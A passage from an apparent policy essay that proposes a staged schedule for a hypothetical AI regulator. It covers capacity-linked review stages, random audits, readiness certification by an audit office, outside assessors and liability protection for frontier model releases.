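In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be reasonable for misinformation, but not for cyberattacks. An open-weight release is irreversible, so it has to pass the test beforehand. A small trial could still help if the developer kept the weights and chose the users carefully. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial. Their model predicts that developers will sometimes run such trials, but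 with more users than would be best for society.

### A schedule for the invented regulator

The hypothetical regulator is limited by the time its staff need to examine the results, which the model leaves out. Its schedule can combine all three kinds of condition. Readiness allows each stage to start early, a latest date prevents endless delay, and evidence of danger moves individual developers ahead of others.

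| Stage | When it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2028, without conditions | All ten developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
| 2 | When the regulator can do 9 reviews a year (20 staff), or January 2029 at the latest | Full reviews of 6 of the 12 yearly releases from the three largest developers, and 3 of the other 28 |
| 3 | When it can do 18 (40 staff), or January 2030 at the latest | Full reviews of all 12 releases from the largest developers, and 6 of the other 28 |
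| 4 | When it can do 40 (88 staff), or January 2032 at the latest | Full reviews of every release |

In the earlier timetable, the power to demand documents and impose fines began a year after the duties. In this one, they begin at the same time, because an official doesn't need a technical team to penalise a company that publishes nothing. Whenever the regulator could not review every release in a group, it would choose which ones to review at random.

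The second stage would do little to deter the seven smaller developers. Each of their releases would have an 11 percent chance of a review. In the earlier example, a quarter of reviews of offending companies ended in a fine, so the chance of a fine would be about 2.7 percent. Even with the maximum fine, the company in that example would be deterred only if that chance were at least 5 percent. In the third stage, the chance of a fine would rise to about 5.4 percent. Until then, the regulator would depend more on complaints and tips from employees to find breaches at smaller companies.

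The regulator should not certify its own readiness, because it might exaggerate to protect its reputation or claim to be unready to avoid blame. The national audit office could do it instead, with help from outside specialists. The office would check that the regulator's positions were filled, then give the staff a model with ten hidden flaws and require them to find at least eight. A team with a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw would pass about 5 percent of the time, while a team with a 90 percent chance would pass about 93 percent of the time. The office would repeat the test every two years with new flaws, since skilled reviewers may leave.

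The office should certify how many sound reviews the regulator can complete, and treat the staff numbers as estimates. If better tools halved the time a review took, 44 people could do the work of 88, and a law that required 88 would delay the last stage unnecessarily.

If the regulator missed a stage, the duty to undergo reviews would still begin on the latest date. The regulator would choose outside assessors to do the reviews it could not manage, and the developers would pay for them. Suppose it had only 20 staff in January 2030. It could do 8 of the 18 reviews itself and supervise the other 10, at 4.8 person-weeks each:

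8 × 48 + 10 × 4.8 = 432 person-weeks

That is just within the 440 that 20 staff can supply. Developers would then gain little from keeping the regulator understaffed, because they would still face reviews and have to pay for some of them.

There might not be enough outside assessors either. In that case, a model awaiting review could be released under the restrictions suggested earlier for new developers, with few users and no published weights. This would be less risky than automatic release and less harmful to the developer than a ban. To stop the wait from becoming a ban in practice, the regulator would have to explain to a court any delay of more than three months.

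After a serious incident, the regulator would also move the developer's next release to the front of the review queue, even if nobody had yet established the cause. Missing a danger could do far more harm than spending 48 person-weeks on an unnecessary review. Relaxing the rules should require stronger evidence, such as two years of reviews without a serious finding, and incident reporting should continue even then.

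Benefits would start in the third stage, because nine reviews a year cannot cover ten developers. A developer that passed a review would get limited protection from lawsuits for 12 months and would have to pass another to renew it. On average, the lottery would miss two or three of the smaller developers each year. Those developers could pay for an outside review, since the regulator would have 16 person-weeks left, enough to supervise three outside reviews.

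If the regulator failed its readiness test, it would grant no new protection until it passed, and existing protection would end on its usual date. Developers that had done nothing wrong would lose out, but they would have a reason to support the regulator's budget. The legislature would still have to release chips in instalments, because it could not get them back by setting an expiry date. The protection scheme would end in January 2034 unless the legislature renewed it. By then, legislators would have at least five years of reviews to examine.
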